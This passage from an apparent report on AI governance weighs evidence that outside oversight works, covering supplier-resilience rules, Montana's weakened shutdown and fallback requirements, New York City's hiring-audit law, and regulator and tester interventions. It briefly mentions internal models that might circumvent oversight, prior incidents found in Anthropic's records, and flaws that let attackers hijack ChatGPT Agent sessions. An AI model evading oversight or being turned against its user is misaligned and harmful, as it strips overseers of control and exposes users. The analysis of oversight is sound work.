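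The best evidence so far concerns compliance. In a 2024 trial run, about 1,000 firms submitted draft registers of their suppliers, and only 6.5% of the registers passed every data-quality check. Half of the rest failed fewer than five of the 116 checks, so many of the mistakes were probably minor. Firms did not have complete supplier records until a regulator asked for them, and the trial gave them a chance to correct those records. It doesn't show that a firm with a perfect register recovers faster.

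Britain has been slower to apply its rules for "critical third parties", which took effect in January 2025 and let regulators set resilience standards for suppliers, require tests and demand incident reports. The rules have no effect until the Treasury designates the companies they apply to, and a year later it had designated none. The House of Commons Treasury Committee complained about the delay and urged the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. An AI developer could qualify if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system.

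Real outages have done little to test these regimes. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted services around the world, including those of several British banks and the tax authority. Britain had not designated Amazon, and the EU did so only four weeks later. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 came before either regime took effect, although British firms were already preparing for older resilience rules. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, reported that this preparation had helped some of them decide which services to restore first. That is encouraging, but the regulator was assessing the effects of its own rules and did not estimate the losses avoided.

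A better study would use the next large outage to compare organisations that lost the same supplier. If banks with tested exit plans recovered in hours while similar organisations without them took days, that would be fairly good evidence that the rules help. Researchers would have to compare firms of similar size and spending, because banks are richer than hospitals and have larger technology departments.

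### What Montana enacted

As introduced, Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 would have combined a kill switch with a required fallback. Anyone deploying an AI system to control critical infrastructure would have had to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause and annually test a plan for running the facility without AI. These requirements come close to making steerability a legal duty, because they address both the shutdown and the disruption it could cause.

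The final text appears to be much weaker. It requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes into account a recognised standard, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI framework. It doesn't expressly require a shutdown capability, a fallback or an annual test, and the deployer can write the policy after the system is running. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance. Some descriptions of the law still mention a mandatory shutdown mechanism, which matches the bill as introduced better than the version that passed.

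Montana's legislature removed the requirements that an inspector could most easily have checked. A careful operator may still include a shutdown procedure and a fallback in its policy, since the standards encourage planning for failures. But Montana is not evidence that mandatory fallbacks work, because the state considered requiring them and did not.

### Oversight that fails and oversight that works

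Critics of structural governance say that companies ignore weak institutions and capture strong ones. New York City is a good example of the first problem. Since July 2023, employers there have had to get an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary of the results. Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and found audit reports from only 18. The law lets employers judge whether their tools are covered, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it.

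The city's enforcement was also poor. Officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while auditors from the state comptroller's office found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. If a rule relies on outsiders to notice violations, they need the skill and time to look for them.

A respected regulator can become too dependent on a company it oversees, as happened in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, a congressional investigation criticised this arrangement and found that Boeing had withheld important information from the regulator. AI regulators could easily become too dependent on developers, who have most of the relevant expertise and all of the internal records.

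Some of the documents that AI developers now publish describe procedures without showing whether staff follow them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to meet California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight, which goes further than H.R. 9917. The framework shows that the laws led OpenAI to write down its procedures, but someone would have to inspect the company's records to find out whether staff follow them.

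In several cases, however, outsiders have changed what a developer did. After METR's request for records exposed the gap in Anthropic's search for incidents, the company widened the search from about 141,000 records to about 481 million. Software flagged 9.2 million of those, and Claude reviewed them, finding the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. The wider search was voluntary, since METR had no legal power to demand it, and Anthropic relied on its own model for the review.

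Government testers have also found flaws that companies then fixed. OpenAI says its voluntary work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute has led to practical improvements in its security. In 2025, the American testers found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with another technique, an attacker could have taken control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

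This is some of the best evidence that structural oversight reduces risk, because a tester can repeat the attack after the repair and see whether it still works. It doesn't show how many people the flaws would have harmed, and it covers only companies that invite testers in. In the institute's Mythos 5 test, the testers themselves had left the internet connection on. Outside overseers also need rules for their own conduct, including limits on what a model can reach while they test it.

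A regulator with legal power can act without a company's consent. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer information about its use of personal data, and a form that let people object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI could have made these changes earlier, but made them only when it was losing access to a market.

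The Italian order concerned privacy, and nobody has shown how much harm the changes prevented. It is still good evidence that developers cannot ignore institutions. The order worked because the regulator could credibly stop the service while few Italians depended on it.
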